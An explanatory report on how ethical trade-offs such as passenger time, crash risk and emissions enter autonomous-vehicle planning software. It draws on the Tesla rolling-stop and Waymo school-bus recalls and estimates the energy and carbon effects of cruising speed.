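# Setting Ethical Rules for Autonomous Vehicles: Climate Effects, Crash Risk and Who Decides

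## How ethical choices enter a self-driving car's software

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within stated conditions, such as a mapped part of one city or motorways in dry weather. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where software can drive anywhere at any time. Nobody had reached level 5 by late 2025. Today's driverless taxis are level 4, which means no one in the car has to watch the road, but the taxis operate only within a set area. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, leads the field in the United States. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 US cities, and the company counts over 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving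 up to the end of June 2026.

Human drivers decide by habit and on the spot how fast to go on an empty road or how much room to give a cyclist. For an autonomous vehicle, people at a company make those decisions in advance for the whole fleet. Some of the decisions are purely technical, but others rank or trade off goods or people, so facts alone cannot settle them. A design setting of this second kind is a value-laden rule. The passenger's time, the safety of people nearby and the climate all matter to how the car should drive. The software will determine how much each one counts, even if nobody chose those weights deliberately.

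### From sensors to steering

Driving software repeatedly cycles through sensing, prediction, planning and control. For sensing, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cars that combine cameras, which can read signs and traffic lights, with lidar, which measures the shape of the surroundings by laser, and radar, which tracks how fast things are moving even in heavy rain or fog. A detailed stored map is another input. The software then estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, plans the car's movements, and turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

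*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lanes) and trajectory planning (the exact short-term motion). In this report, "planner" means the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, which covers behaviour and trajectory planning. A path here includes its timing, so staying in one lane at 90 km/h and staying in it at 110 km/h are two different paths.

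A common way to build a planner is to propose many paths, score each one and drive the best. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a research system, is a simple example. It scores a fixed set of possible paths for the scene ahead and picks the one with the highest score. In *CLOVER* (2026), also a research planner, each candidate path consists of eight positions at half-second intervals over the next four seconds. A neural network predicts how well each candidate would avoid collisions, stay within the drivable area, keep a margin of time before any potential collision, make progress and ride comfortably. A fixed formula then combines those ratings into one number.

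Ethical choices enter through that final number, because the formula has to put progress, comfort and other people's safety on one scale, though they are different things.

### Cost functions, weights and hard limits

Engineers often express the score as a cost, so that lower is better. A cost function is the formula that scores each candidate path, and the planner chooses the path with the lowest score. A weight is a number that sets how much one item in the formula counts relative to the others. A hard limit is a condition the planner may not break, even to do better on other items.

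An invented example illustrates all three. A car comes up behind a slow lorry on a motorway, and its planner has three candidate paths: pass briskly, pass gently, or stay behind. Each path's cost is the delay in seconds times a time weight, plus the energy used times an energy weight. The time weight stays at 2 while the energy weight varies.

| Candidate path | Delay (seconds) | Energy (units) | Cost at energy weight 1 | Cost at energy weight 2 | Cost at energy weight 5 |
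|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass briskly | 0 | 6 | **6** | 12 | 30 |
| Pass gently | 2 | 3 | 7 | **10** | 19 |
| Stay behind | 6 | 1 | 13 | 14 | **17** |

With an energy weight of 1, the car passes the lorry briskly. At 2 it passes gently, and at 5 it stays behind, although the road, the lorry and the engine are the same in all three cases. If the brisk pass would take the car over the speed limit, and the designers have made that limit a hard one, the software rules out the brisk pass before scoring the options, however much time it would save. The gentle pass then wins even at an energy weight of 1.

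Real formulas have more parts but the same structure. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) publish theirs in full in *Mosaic*. Their system takes one proposal from a rule-based planner and one from a learned planner, rejects any that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, and scores the rest. If it rejects both, the car makes an emergency stop. The score starts with a weighted average in which time-to-collision, meaning how soon the car would hit something if it kept its present speed and heading, has a weight of 7, progress along the route has 5 and comfort has 2. The system then multiplies this average by separate scores for collisions, staying in the drivable area and not driving against traffic, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero.

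The time-to-collision score runs from 0 to 1 over three seconds, so losing one second of margin gives up a third of that score's weight of 7. Offsetting the loss takes nearly half of the full progress score, which has a weight of 5. Le Large and colleagues give sensible reasons for the ordering: time-to-collision is the most immediate safety signal, progress is the main aim of driving, and comfort breaks ties. These reasons support weighting time-to-collision above progress, but they do not justify somebody's choice of 7 and 5 over, say, 9 and 4.

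Hard limits also involve ethical judgments. The check in *Mosaic* looks for *at-fault* collisions, so what looks like a geometric test depends on an idea about blame. A hard limit also constrains only the car's plan, so it can't prevent every collision. The check assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, which they sometimes don't. In simulated tests, it reduced at-fault collisions from 25 with either planner alone to 16.

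The formula in *Mosaic* leaves out energy use, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The comfort score may discourage some wasteful acceleration, but only as a side effect. This omission is no particular fault in a research project that aimed to do well on a standard driving test, but it shows how a value can enter the software without anyone having argued for it.

### Programming values in or learning them from people

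Machine ethics is the general study of which ethical principles a machine's own decisions should follow and how to build them in. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) argued that machines need to represent ethical principles explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics* (Baum and Owe, 2023) separates the field from the question of how humans should value machines, and ties it to the old robotics formula "sense/think/act". A robot needs some principle for deciding how to act on what it senses.

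*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sets out the approaches that most later writers use. In top-down design, the designers choose the principles and program them in. In bottom-up design, the machine learns its values by observing what people do or from their feedback. Hybrids combine the two. Anderson and Anderson's system is something of a hybrid, because it derived a principle from example cases that people had already judged correctly and then used that principle to guide its behaviour.

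The *Mosaic* weights are top-down because the designers entered them by hand. A bottom-up car would drive the way its human examples drove. *SparseDriveV2* mentions closeness to human demonstrations as one thing a scorer may measure. A planner that relied heavily on that measure would pick up people's habits along with their skill, including driving fast if the people in the recordings did.

Working systems mix these approaches, and the values can be harder to find in them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driver that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, so people choose what earns a reward instead of programming each manoeuvre. A second AI system, the Critic, flags driving that needs correcting, and Waymo tunes it to catch problems with safety, traffic law, smoothness and comfort. These posts give no figures for how the company trades one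 of those off against another. A separate layer serves as a hard limit on the learned driver. It checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Some companies have gone further and trained a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands, an approach known as end-to-end. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks, though Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so. In a pure end-to-end system, there may be no number that a regulator could read as the weight on a cyclist's safety or on energy use. The training data and training signal set that weight, and regulators have to infer it from how the car behaves.

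Designers of learned systems still make ethical choices when they decide which drivers the system should copy and which behaviour to reward.

### Faster or slower

Most writing on the ethics of autonomous vehicles is about crashes. Lin's *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) opens with a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. Such "trolley problems", named after a philosopher's puzzle about a runaway tram, have produced a sizable literature. Baum and Owe think the environmental effects of these vehicles are arguably much more important and have received far less attention.

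In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asks whether an autonomous vehicle should travel faster, which saves its occupants time, or slower, which saves energy and spares others environmental harm. Driving slower benefits "almost everyone else", in his words, including future generations, who will live with the greenhouse gases.

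A self-driving car faces this choice whenever the road ahead is clear enough for it to go at more than one speed, even when nobody would die. The stakes on any one trip are tiny, and whether they add up to much across a fleet would have to be measured.

Baum grants that carmakers may well let occupants choose how fast the car goes, especially where the occupants own it. But the car still needs a default speed because people often neglect to choose, and whoever sets the default decides for them. Having the car learn from its occupants' past choices doesn't solve the problem either, because the people who bear the pollution from faster trips would have no say, only the occupants who enjoy them.

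Better facts can settle the choice only if they show that one path is at least as good as the others on every count and better on some. No sensible set of weights would reject that path. If driving slower turned out to save no energy on a certain road, for example, the car might as well go faster. But when each option is better at something, facts are not enough. In the lorry example, two engineers could agree on every measured delay and unit of energy in the table and still disagree about whether the energy weight should be 1 or 5. Lin says such weights are "not intrinsic to or discoverable by science or engineering". People have to stipulate them and, ideally, agree on them.

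The law only narrows the choice, since a speed limit still leaves a range of speeds beneath it. A carbon price would help more because it would make energy use and travel time comparable, but that price depends on how much the losses of people not yet born should count today. Copying the average human driver may look neutral, but it assumes that a machine should drive as fast as people do. That assumption is doubtful if human drivers mostly ignore the harm in question.

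Lin also argues that we forgive a startled driver who swerves badly because the driver had no time to think, whereas programmers and manufacturers do have time and so bear more responsibility. The same is true, even more clearly, of someone who chooses a car's cruising speed in advance.

### What the rule should be, and who may set it

Baum's example raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is what the rule should be, such as how much an hour of a passenger's time should count against a tonne of carbon dioxide or a small risk to a pedestrian. The second is who is entitled to decide this, when other people ride in the car and still others share the road and the climate with it.

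Someone can have a good argument for a rule without having the authority to set it, and a legitimate authority can still choose a bad rule. For example, a person might be convinced that cars should drive slower for the sake of the climate but object to a manufacturer imposing this on its customers. Another might think a legislature has set the energy weight too low but accept that it had the right to set it.

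Baum's main argument is that designers can't avoid ethical choices by asking society what it wants and building that. They must first decide whose views to include, how to find them out and how to combine them, and different decisions produce different cars.

Turning an ordinary driving choice into a rule with some authority therefore takes several steps. In practice people will go back and forth between the steps, because a dispute about whose views count can reopen a valuation that seemed settled.

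1. Spot the choice, and check that it really does trade off goods or people.
2. Estimate what each option would do to travel time, crash risk, energy use and anything else at stake.
3. Decide how much those effects matter, including effects on people who are far away or not yet born.
4. Write the result into the software as weights and hard limits, or into the data and rewards that train it.
5. Decide whose ethical views should shape the rule, how to learn what they are and how to combine them.
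6. Settle whether the owner, the manufacturer or the state has the authority to set the rule, within what the law already requires.

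## Finding the driving choices that need an ethical rule

A design team can find most of its value-laden choices by asking, for each of the car's settings, who is better off and who is worse off when the team raises or lowers it. The table does this for seven settings that any autonomous vehicle needs. If a learned planner has no explicit setting, the team has to measure how the car drives.

| Setting | Example of the choice | Who gains | Who bears the cost |
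|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 110 km/h instead of 100 on a clear motorway | Occupants, who arrive sooner | Anyone the car might hit, and people harmed by the extra emissions |
| Following gap | One second behind the next car instead of two | Other traffic, which gets more road space | People in both cars, who have less margin if the front one brakes |
| Acceleration | Pulling away hard when the light turns green | Occupants and the drivers queuing behind | Pedestrians still on the crossing, and people harmed by the extra emissions |
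| Position in the lane | Moving over to give a cyclist more room | The cyclist | Occupants and oncoming drivers, who pass closer to each other |
| Yielding | Waiting for a pedestrian who may or may not cross | The pedestrian | Occupants and the traffic behind |
| Routing | Cutting through a residential street to avoid a jam | Occupants | Residents, who get the noise, fumes and danger |
| Unavoidable crash | Swerving instead of braking in a straight line | Whoever was in the old path | Whoever is in the new one |

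Following closely mostly helps people in other cars, though it can look selfish. At 100 km/h, a motorway lane of five-metre cars carries about 1,650 cars an hour with two-second gaps and about 3,050 with one-second gaps. Other drivers get the extra capacity, while the people in each pair of cars face more crash risk because the rear car has half as long to react when the front one brakes. The benefit appears only when a large share of the traffic follows closely, since one car doing so adds almost nothing to capacity.

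Yielding has a similar complication. A car that waits for everyone near the kerb helps pedestrians, but once people learn that these cars always stop, they may step into the road wherever they like, and traffic on a busy street could become very slow.

Some situations involve several rows at once. The speed at which a car passes a line of parked vehicles also affects the risk to pedestrians its sensors can't yet see. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Driving at walking pace beside every parked car would protect children in this position but make many city trips very slow, so somebody has to choose a speed in between.

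A team that inspected only the planner would still miss some large effects. Baum and Owe point out that autonomous vehicles could help the environment by optimising trips for energy efficiency, but could harm it by drawing people away from public transport, walking and cycling. Optimising trips is a matter of routing and speed settings. Whether people switch from other ways of travelling depends more on the fare and on how pleasant the ride is, which a company might never think of as ethical settings.

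### The dispute over trolley cases

Writers disagree about whether trolley cases can help fill in the last row of the table. Basl and Behrends observe in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that this question is prominent in both public and academic discussion.

Crashes were a reasonable place to start looking for choices that need an ethical rule. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that even a car with perfect sensors and software will sometimes crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side can't avoid a distracted lorry driver coming up behind. In other crashes the car has options. Goodall describes a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on,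 for a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time but probably leads to a severe one.

Programmers have to decide in advance how the car chooses. To compare the three paths, the software has to estimate how likely each outcome is and rate how bad it would be. Goodall regards estimating likelihood as the hardest task technically and rating severity as the hardest morally, because rating severity puts death, injury and property damage on one scale.

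Patrick Lin argues similarly for taking these dilemmas seriously. Cars can't avoid every crash, so designers also have to think about how they should crash. Designers who program a car to steer towards the less harmful collision are in effect choosing whom or what it hits. Lin thinks the public deserves to know how they make that choice.

Many people in the industry think the trolley problem is a distraction. Iagnemma, writing as the head of Motional, which develops autonomous vehicles, argues in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* that human drivers face a real trolley problem only if they see the collision coming in time to consider alternatives, have exactly one alternative, which is also fatal, and can still steer into it. He expects autonomous vehicles to make such cases even rarer, because they notice danger earlier and can usually find more than two ways out. He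 adds that regulators could do little with the trolley problem, since philosophers discuss it precisely because they don't agree on the answer.

I see no good reason to doubt that fatal dilemmas are rare, though Iagnemma has a commercial interest in drawing public attention away from them.

Rare cases still matter, because a large enough fleet will encounter them and the car involved will respond in some way.

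The other common objection is that trolley cases assume certainty. The driver in a trolley case knows that five people will die on one track and one on the other, whereas a car has only probabilities. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey replies that it can help to work out what to do when the outcomes are certain before adding risk, and that trolley cases can be written to include probabilities.

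Berkey gives the example of a bus that has swerved into the path of an autonomous car on a narrow cliffside road. The car has one person inside. If it keeps going, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will have a 90 per cent chance of going over the cliff, killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying and, if he survives, a 50 per cent chance of serious injury, while the bus has a 99 per cent chance of carrying on safely. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car keeps going and at most about 0.4 if it hits the wall, even if everyone on the bus would die in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

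Only a rule that put the car's occupant far ahead of everyone else would keep the car in its lane. Defenders of dilemmas have this in mind when they say that dilemmas isolate principles. Lin makes the same point about simplified cases in general, which strip away detail so that people can study one variable at a time. The variable here is how much priority the occupant gets, which also affects how closely a car should follow others and how much room it should give a cyclist. Berkey adds that the first owners of autonomous vehicles will probably be richer than average, so an occupant-first rule would shift risk onto poorer people in ordinary cars.

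The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the hard questions come from mundane situations, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and calls the extreme ones a distraction. An engineer has to specify how early the car should slow down, and a principle such as "protect pedestrians" doesn't supply that number. The software then applies the number everywhere the fleet drives. If a setting saved ten seconds on each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips, passengers would gain nearly 1,400 hours a week in total, and any added risk or delay for pedestrians would add up in the same way.

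Himmelreich also thinks that these questions need a political answer. They concern everyone in a city, including people who only encounter the cars at a crossing, so the city or society has to agree on how to balance the competing interests rather than rely on one person's considered view about a trolley case.

Baum and Owe's complaint that environmental effects are neglected also applies to this everyday debate. People can weigh safety against delay at crossings and left turns at length without mentioning fuel, and those harmed by the climate effects aren't at the crossing.

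Himmelreich has the better argument for a team deciding what to work on first. Crash dilemmas are useful for checking whether the team accepts the principle behind a setting, but they leave out most of the entries in the table, so they're a poor way to find the settings.

### Rolling stops at Tesla

Companies have already made such choices on public roads, and a few are well documented because a regulator got involved. In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" function to some users of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that a person had to supervise. The function let the car go through an all-way stop, where every driver faces a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

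Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for the function to operate. It had to be turned on in the car's profile settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. The system also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

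The function was carefully engineered, and it involved a clear trade-off. It saved occupants and the drivers behind them a few seconds, but it put anyone the sensors had missed at slightly more risk and broke a traffic rule that other people rely on. Pedestrians had no say in how Tesla designed and limited the function, or in the profile setting that determined whether a particular car used it.

The regulator prompted the correction, at least indirectly. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January decided on a recall, described in the filing as voluntary. A software update then disabled rolling stops on 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022), but NHTSA thought the function posed a safety risk.

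Musk and the regulator may have disagreed about the fact of how often the sensors would miss somebody. Or they may have agreed that the risk was tiny but disagreed about whether a few seconds justified it. The public record doesn't show which. More testing could resolve the first disagreement, but the second would need a different remedy.

A year later, US regulators pressed Tesla into recalling nearly 363,000 vehicles, according to Fortune (2023), because the system could behave unsafely around junctions, again including at stop signs, and didn't always follow speed limits. Tesla has still kept selectable driving styles. Later versions of the software let the driver choose among named speed profiles, and the faster ones also change lanes more often. Tesla decides which profiles exist and the driver picks one, but much of the added risk falls on people outside the car.

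### Assertive driving and school buses at Waymo

Waymo, rather than the passenger, chooses how boldly its cars drive. The cars were known for years as timid, but by 2025 they had become more assertive, and Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

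Ludwick gives the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either, so telling a self-driving car to obey the law doesn't settle what it should do. A human driver would go round the truck, and now a Waymo does too.

The people Bindley interviewed divide much as one would expect from the table. A regular passenger who used to avoid Waymos for trips downtown now takes them, though she sometimes finds they pass very close to other cars. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had crossed in front of it. He liked the cars better when they followed traffic law strictly.

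Waymo argues that more assertive driving need not make anyone worse off. David Margines, another product director, said in an interview quoted by SFist (2025) that an assertive driver is more predictable to others. The company maintains that the change has made its cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data behind this claim. Waymo also reports 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, but that comparison doesn't show whether an assertive Waymo is safer than a timid one. If it is, the change may have almost no downside, but otherwise it gives passengers quicker trips partly by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

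Nobody outside the company appears to have reversed the change. Police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo in September 2025 for an illegal U-turn but could not yet ticket a car without a driver. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular violations, so it's unclear whether the new driving style was related to the U-turn.

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a conflict between two sensible rules. Its cars had to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, since children may be crossing. They also had to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company released software in August 2025 that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped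 for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car away while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Nothing in the filing suggests that anyone at Waymo decided that clearing the road mattered more than waiting for children. The priority rule already existed and had caused no known trouble of this kind. A change to the prediction software made it a bad ethical rule, so a team has to recheck its list even after updates that look purely technical. It also has to check what happens when two rules apply at once.

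Several groups helped to correct the fault. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo in Atlanta had driven around a bus as students were getting off. Because the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Police and local authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo has linked to the fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as reported in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

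Waymo's engineers had meanwhile traced the fault to software that put getting out of another vehicle's way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to correct this, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It said no collisions had resulted. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA also asked Waymo for what is in effect a value-laden rule, the criteria by which a car, or a remote assistant, decides that the car may pass a stopped school bus.

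The update didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

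In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

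### A test for value-laden settings

These cases mix factual mistakes with disagreements about what matters, and a design team needs to separate the two. A simple test, suggested by the two engineers in the lorry example, is whether people who agreed on all the facts would still set the car differently.

The remote assistant's answer in Austin fails the test. Anyone who knew that the bus had its signals on would have told the car to wait, so the remedy is better information. The rolling stop passes because two people might accept the same estimates, say one extra minor injury for every so many million junctions and the same saving in time, and still disagree about whether to accept the trade, which more data wouldn't resolve.

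A single incident can contain both kinds of problem. Whether the bus in Austin had its signals on was a question of fact. But Waymo also has to decide how sure a car should be before it drives past what might be a loading school bus. This is a value judgment, because a stricter standard protects children but makes more cars stop in the road unnecessarily. Waymo would have to choose that standard even if its assistants made no mistakes.

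People rarely agree on all the facts, so the team has to stipulate them. It can ask everyone to assume the same estimates for delay, crash risk and energy use, and see whether they still choose differently. If they now agree, their disagreement was about the estimates.

It also matters whom the team asks. Two engineers who both drive to work may agree on a cruising speed because they share the same priorities, which makes an ethical choice look like a technical one. It would be better to ask a car commuter and a cyclist who use the same road.

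## Estimating how driving choices change emissions

Once a design team has identified a value-laden setting, it has to estimate the effects of each option. For cruising speed, the time lost by driving more slowly is easy to calculate. The carbon dioxide saved is harder to estimate because it depends on the car, the road, the energy source and how much electricity the car's computers use.

### Energy use at a steady speed

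A car holding a steady speed on a level road uses energy to overcome air drag and rolling resistance and to power onboard equipment. Drag rises with the square of speed, so it is about 40 per cent higher at 130 km/h than at 110 km/h. Rolling resistance, which comes mainly from the tyres flexing, stays nearly constant. Equipment such as heating and computers draws power throughout the trip, so it uses more energy per kilometre when the car goes slower.

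Together these give the energy the car uses per metre:

**E = (kv² + R) / η + P / v**

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *k* combines the density of the air with the size and shape of the car, and *R* is rolling resistance. *η* is the share of the battery's energy that reaches the wheels, and *P* is the power the equipment draws.

As the car speeds up, the drag part of E grows at a rate of 2kv/η, while the equipment part shrinks at a rate of P/v². Energy use is lowest at the speed where those two rates are equal:

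**v = ∛(ηP / 2k)**

Rolling resistance doesn't affect the most energy-efficient speed because it uses the same energy per kilometre at any speed. That speed rises with the cube root of the power drawn by onboard equipment, so doubling it would take eight times the power.

The table shows the results in watt-hours per kilometre for a mid-sized electric car weighing 1.8 tonnes, using typical values of 0.39 for *k*, 177 newtons for *R* and 0.85 for *η*.

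| Speed | Ordinary equipment (0.5 kW) | With a 1 kW driving computer (1.5 kW) | With the computer and 2 kW of heating (3.5 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 87 | 137 | 237 |
| 30 km/h | 83 | 117 | 183 |
| 40 km/h | 86 | 111 | 161 |
| 60 km/h | 101 | 118 | 151 |
| 110 km/h | 181 | 190 | 209 |
| 130 km/h | 228 | 235 | 251 |
| Speed of least energy use | 29 km/h | 42 km/h | 56 km/h |

With the computer running, slowing from 40 km/h to 20 km/h raises energy use by 23 per cent. A driverless car that slows down this much on a residential street may protect children, but it doesn't save energy. On a motorway, most of the energy goes to overcoming drag, so the slower speed uses less energy in every column of the table. A petrol car's most efficient speed is higher, usually between 50 and 80 km/h, because its engine wastes a lot of fuel under light load.

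So "slower is greener" is a sound rule for motorways and a poor one for city streets.

### A hundred kilometres of motorway

We can now put numbers on Baum's question about driving faster or slower. Suppose an autonomous car has 100 km of clear motorway ahead and can cruise at 130 or 110 km/h. The electric version is the car in the table with its driving computer on and its heating off. The petrol version has the same weight, shape and equipment.

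| | At 130 km/h | At 110 km/h | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 46 min 9 s | 54 min 33 s | 8 min 24 s longer |
| Electricity from the grid | 26 kWh | 21 kWh | 5 kWh less |
| Carbon dioxide, electric car | 10.5 kg | 8.5 kg | 2.0 kg less |
| Petrol | 7.8 litres | 6.4 litres | 1.4 litres less |
| Carbon dioxide, petrol car | 17.9 kg | 14.7 kg | 3.2 kg less |

These figures are calculated from some round assumptions. Charging loses 10 per cent of the electricity, and the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, somewhat below the recent world average. The petrol engine converts 30 per cent of the fuel's energy into useful work, and its alternator converts 65 per cent of the energy it receives into electricity. A litre of petrol contains 8.9 kWh of energy and releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide when it burns. The figures exclude emissions from building the car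 and from extracting and refining the oil.

The petrol saving is sensitive to engine efficiency. If efficiency drops from 30 to 29 per cent under the lighter load at 110 km/h, the saving falls from 3.2 kg to 2.7 kg.

The electric saving is far more sensitive to the grid. It is 0.25 kg where power stations emit 50 grams per kilowatt-hour and 4 kg where they emit 800. The same setting in the same car can therefore save sixteen times as much in emissions in one country as in another. Strictly, the saving should be calculated from the emissions of the power station that would produce less if the car drew 5 kWh less, rather than from the grid average. That is often a gas or coal plant, even on a fairly clean grid.

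Based on the table's figures, slowing down saves about 23 kg of carbon dioxide per hour of delay in the petrol car and 14 kg in the electric one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the money value of a tonne of carbon dioxide, the money value of an hour, and the number of people in the car. Four occupants lose four times as much time as one, for nearly the same carbon saving. An empty robotaxi on its way to a depot can drive slower without delaying any passenger, though the company loses some use of the car. A single default speed for the whole fleet does not account for these differences, although the software easily could.

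For a petrol car driven 10,000 km a year on clear motorways, the slower setting would cut annual emissions by about 320 kg and add 14 hours of travel time for each person on board. For a million such cars, that comes to 320,000 tonnes and at least 14 million hours a year, enough to make the choice of setting worth debating.

### Where Baum's 13 per cent comes from

Baum supports his example with a finding that the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varies by 13 per cent per mile depending on their programming. He adds that this would make an enormous difference across a global fleet. The figure comes from a study of how cars follow each other, and its authors have since corrected it.

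US fuel-economy ratings rely on a test in which a trained driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car on rollers, so they leave out any effect of driving software. Mersky and Samaras (2016), in *Fuel economy testing of autonomous vehicles*, proposed a way to include it. They simulated an automated car starting five metres behind a lead car that drove the official city or highway schedule on a straight, level, single-lane road. The automated car's program controlled how it followed, and the resulting speeds became a new schedule for the fuel test.

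The researchers tested three driving programs. One was designed to keep a three-second gap behind the car ahead, and another to hold a set speed whenever the road allowed. The third was given the lead car's position for the next few seconds, as it might be if the cars communicated, and used this to change speed less often. The researchers then used a published fuel model to estimate consumption for three petrol cars and a hybrid.

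Compared with the standard schedules, fuel economy ranged from 3 per cent worse to 10 per cent better, and Baum's 13 per cent is the difference between those two figures. The 10 per cent improvement was an outlier from a single city run with a 2007 Chevrolet Malibu. The program with advance knowledge, which did best overall, improved fuel economy by 2 to 6 per cent in the city and 1 to 3 per cent on the highway.

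Samaras and Mersky (2018) reported in *Corrigendum to 'Fuel economy testing of autonomous vehicles'* that they had made errors in programming two of the three methods. The corrected results range from 3 per cent worse fuel economy to 5 per cent better, a spread of 8 percentage points instead of 13. The correction also changed the ranking. On the standard schedules, the program that aims for a fixed gap now always improved fuel economy and beat the one with advance knowledge, while the program that aims for a set speed never improved it. Baum could not have used the published correction, because a journal had accepted his paper in September 2017.

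The correction also changed the result for following distance. The original analysis found that gap size made no difference to fuel use, but the corrected one found that longer gaps saved fuel. Longer gaps are therefore better for both the climate and safety, though they reduce road capacity.

Even the corrected figure doesn't directly answer Baum's question. Every simulated car had to keep up with the same lead car and stay below 60 mph, so none saved fuel by cruising more slowly. For the motorway trip above, slowing from 130 to 110 km/h cuts energy use by about 19 per cent in the electric car and 18 per cent in the petrol car. Baum was right that programming matters a good deal, and on motorways speed has a larger effect than the figure he cited for it.

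The fuel model's accuracy is also in some doubt. In earlier road tests, its estimates for individual vehicles differed from measured fuel economy by up to 36 per cent. Mersky and Samaras defend the model because it ranks driving patterns correctly, and they compare simulated results only with each other. That helps, but the model may still be too imprecise to reliably detect differences of 3 or 5 per cent.

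In *Energy Efficiency and Emission Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Chang, Yang and Zhao (2018) object that a test with one lead car leaves out the surrounding traffic and the infrastructure, and they propose measuring a car's consumption on real roads instead. Their method sorts recorded driving from many vehicles into typical stretches of speed and acceleration, finds the closest match for each stretch in the tested car's own driving, and weights the results by how common each stretch is. Unlike a test with a fixed schedule, this would reward software that avoids wasteful braking in traffic.

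The choice of test affects how companies write the software. If a car's official rating doesn't reflect gentle driving, the manufacturer has little commercial reason to prioritize it. Mersky (2021) later recommended that the US Environmental Protection Agency begin with voluntary credits for efficient automation and, as the market grows, consider compulsory tests with penalties for automation that worsens fuel economy.

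### Tests with real cars

Since then, engineers have tested real cars on closed tracks while a computer simulates the traffic around them. The car brakes for the simulated vehicles, and the engineers measure the fuel or electricity it uses. These tests mostly concern smooth driving in traffic, which the steady-speed formula leaves out.

Driving smoothly saves energy because every stop wastes some. The 1.8-tonne car in the table has 48 watt-hours of kinetic energy at 50 km/h. Accelerating back to that speed after a full stop takes about 57 watt-hours from the battery, as much as driving half a kilometre at 50 km/h. A petrol car loses most of its kinetic energy as heat in the brakes, while an electric car recovers part of it.

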